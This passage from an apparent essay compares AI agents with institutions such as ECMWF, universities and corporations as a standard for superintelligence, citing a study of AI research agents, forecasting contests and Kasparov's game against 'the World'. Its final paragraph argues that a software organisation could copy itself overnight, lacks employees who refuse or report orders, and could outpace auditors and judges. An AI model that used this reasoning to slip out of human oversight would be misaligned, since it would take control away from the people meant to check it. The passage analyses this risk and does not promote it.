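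The study has several limits. It covered only two papers. The markers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent had to write one even if it had nothing to report. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published the reviews, and the agent's paper from one of the projects is also public. They plan further tests with newer models, since the result only describes what agents could do in mid-2026.

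Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test, because an institution whose work is a good standard for comparison can still judge other work unreliably. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company could also exploit repeated attempts by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the ones that got in.

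### What institutions do besides answering questions

Institutions also take responsibility for their work. If a bridge falls down, the engineering firm has to explain its calculations and may have to pay. No benchmark measures this responsibility, and it isn't clear that one could. Liability depends on the law, so a higher score would not make an AI system responsible for anything. This is a reason not to hand over an institution's job because of a good score alone, but it doesn't show that the system is less capable.

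Lasting for decades is partly an ability. ECMWF has kept its forecasts running through several generations of staff, with new employees learning from the records. The research agents began to forget their instructions within six days, exceeding page limits and ignoring the time set for exploration. Forecasting contests hardly test endurance. The Metaculus Cup, for example, covers only four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-term forecasts among the abilities AI has yet to prove, since no researcher wants to wait fifty years for the results. The long wait is an obstacle to testing people too.

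The objection about choosing questions is the strongest, because deciding what to work on is often the hardest part of research. People wrote the questions for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, and they wrote the questions or question templates for every forecasting contest above. Good Judgment says it collects topics from people with real decisions to make, and suspects that forecasts otherwise become a parlour game. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic said that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions. That may well be true, but producing questions is easy, and he gave no evidence that the models' questions are worth asking.

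Some institutions, however, don't choose their questions. ECMWF has the fixed task of forecasting the weather every day, so a comparison on error alone is convincing. It would be much less convincing for a university, which chooses its questions.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

If groups can do what no individual can, some of them may already be superintelligent. Airbus and Boeing, for example, routinely design and build airliners, which no single person could do. The novelist Charles Stross argued in a 2017 talk that corporations are a slow kind of artificial intelligence, with goals that can diverge from those of the people inside them. People who accept that some groups are superintelligent sometimes add that superintelligence is nothing new and that societies already have laws for controlling it.

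Kasparov's 1999 chess game against "the World" is a good counterexample. He played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after several strong young players had made suggestions, and he won after four months. He later admitted that he had been reading the forum where his opponents discussed their plans, so the contest wasn't entirely fair, but the team still didn't play better than one champion.

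Defenders of corporations can reply that voting is a poor way to organise a group, and that a sensible company would have hired Kasparov. That company would play only about as well as Kasparov. A company can far exceed its best employee on work that can be divided, such as designing an airliner, but when one person has to hold the whole problem in mind, it can do little more than find the right person.

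Ngo's measure helps locate the disagreement. A company of 100,000 people can beat any individual at many year-long projects, so on those tasks it meets the standard for n = 1. It can't meet the standard for n = 8 billion, because the eight billion include its own staff, who could do the same work. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence also excludes today's companies, since it requires a system to far outperform everything that exists now.

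The reassurance about laws is weaker than the comparison with institutions. A company can't copy its best engineer or make her think a hundred times faster, and it needs employees who may refuse an order or report it to the police. Auditors and judges can keep up with a company because its staff think at the same speed as them. An organisation made of software could double its workforce overnight if it could pay for the chips, and its members would all have the same training.
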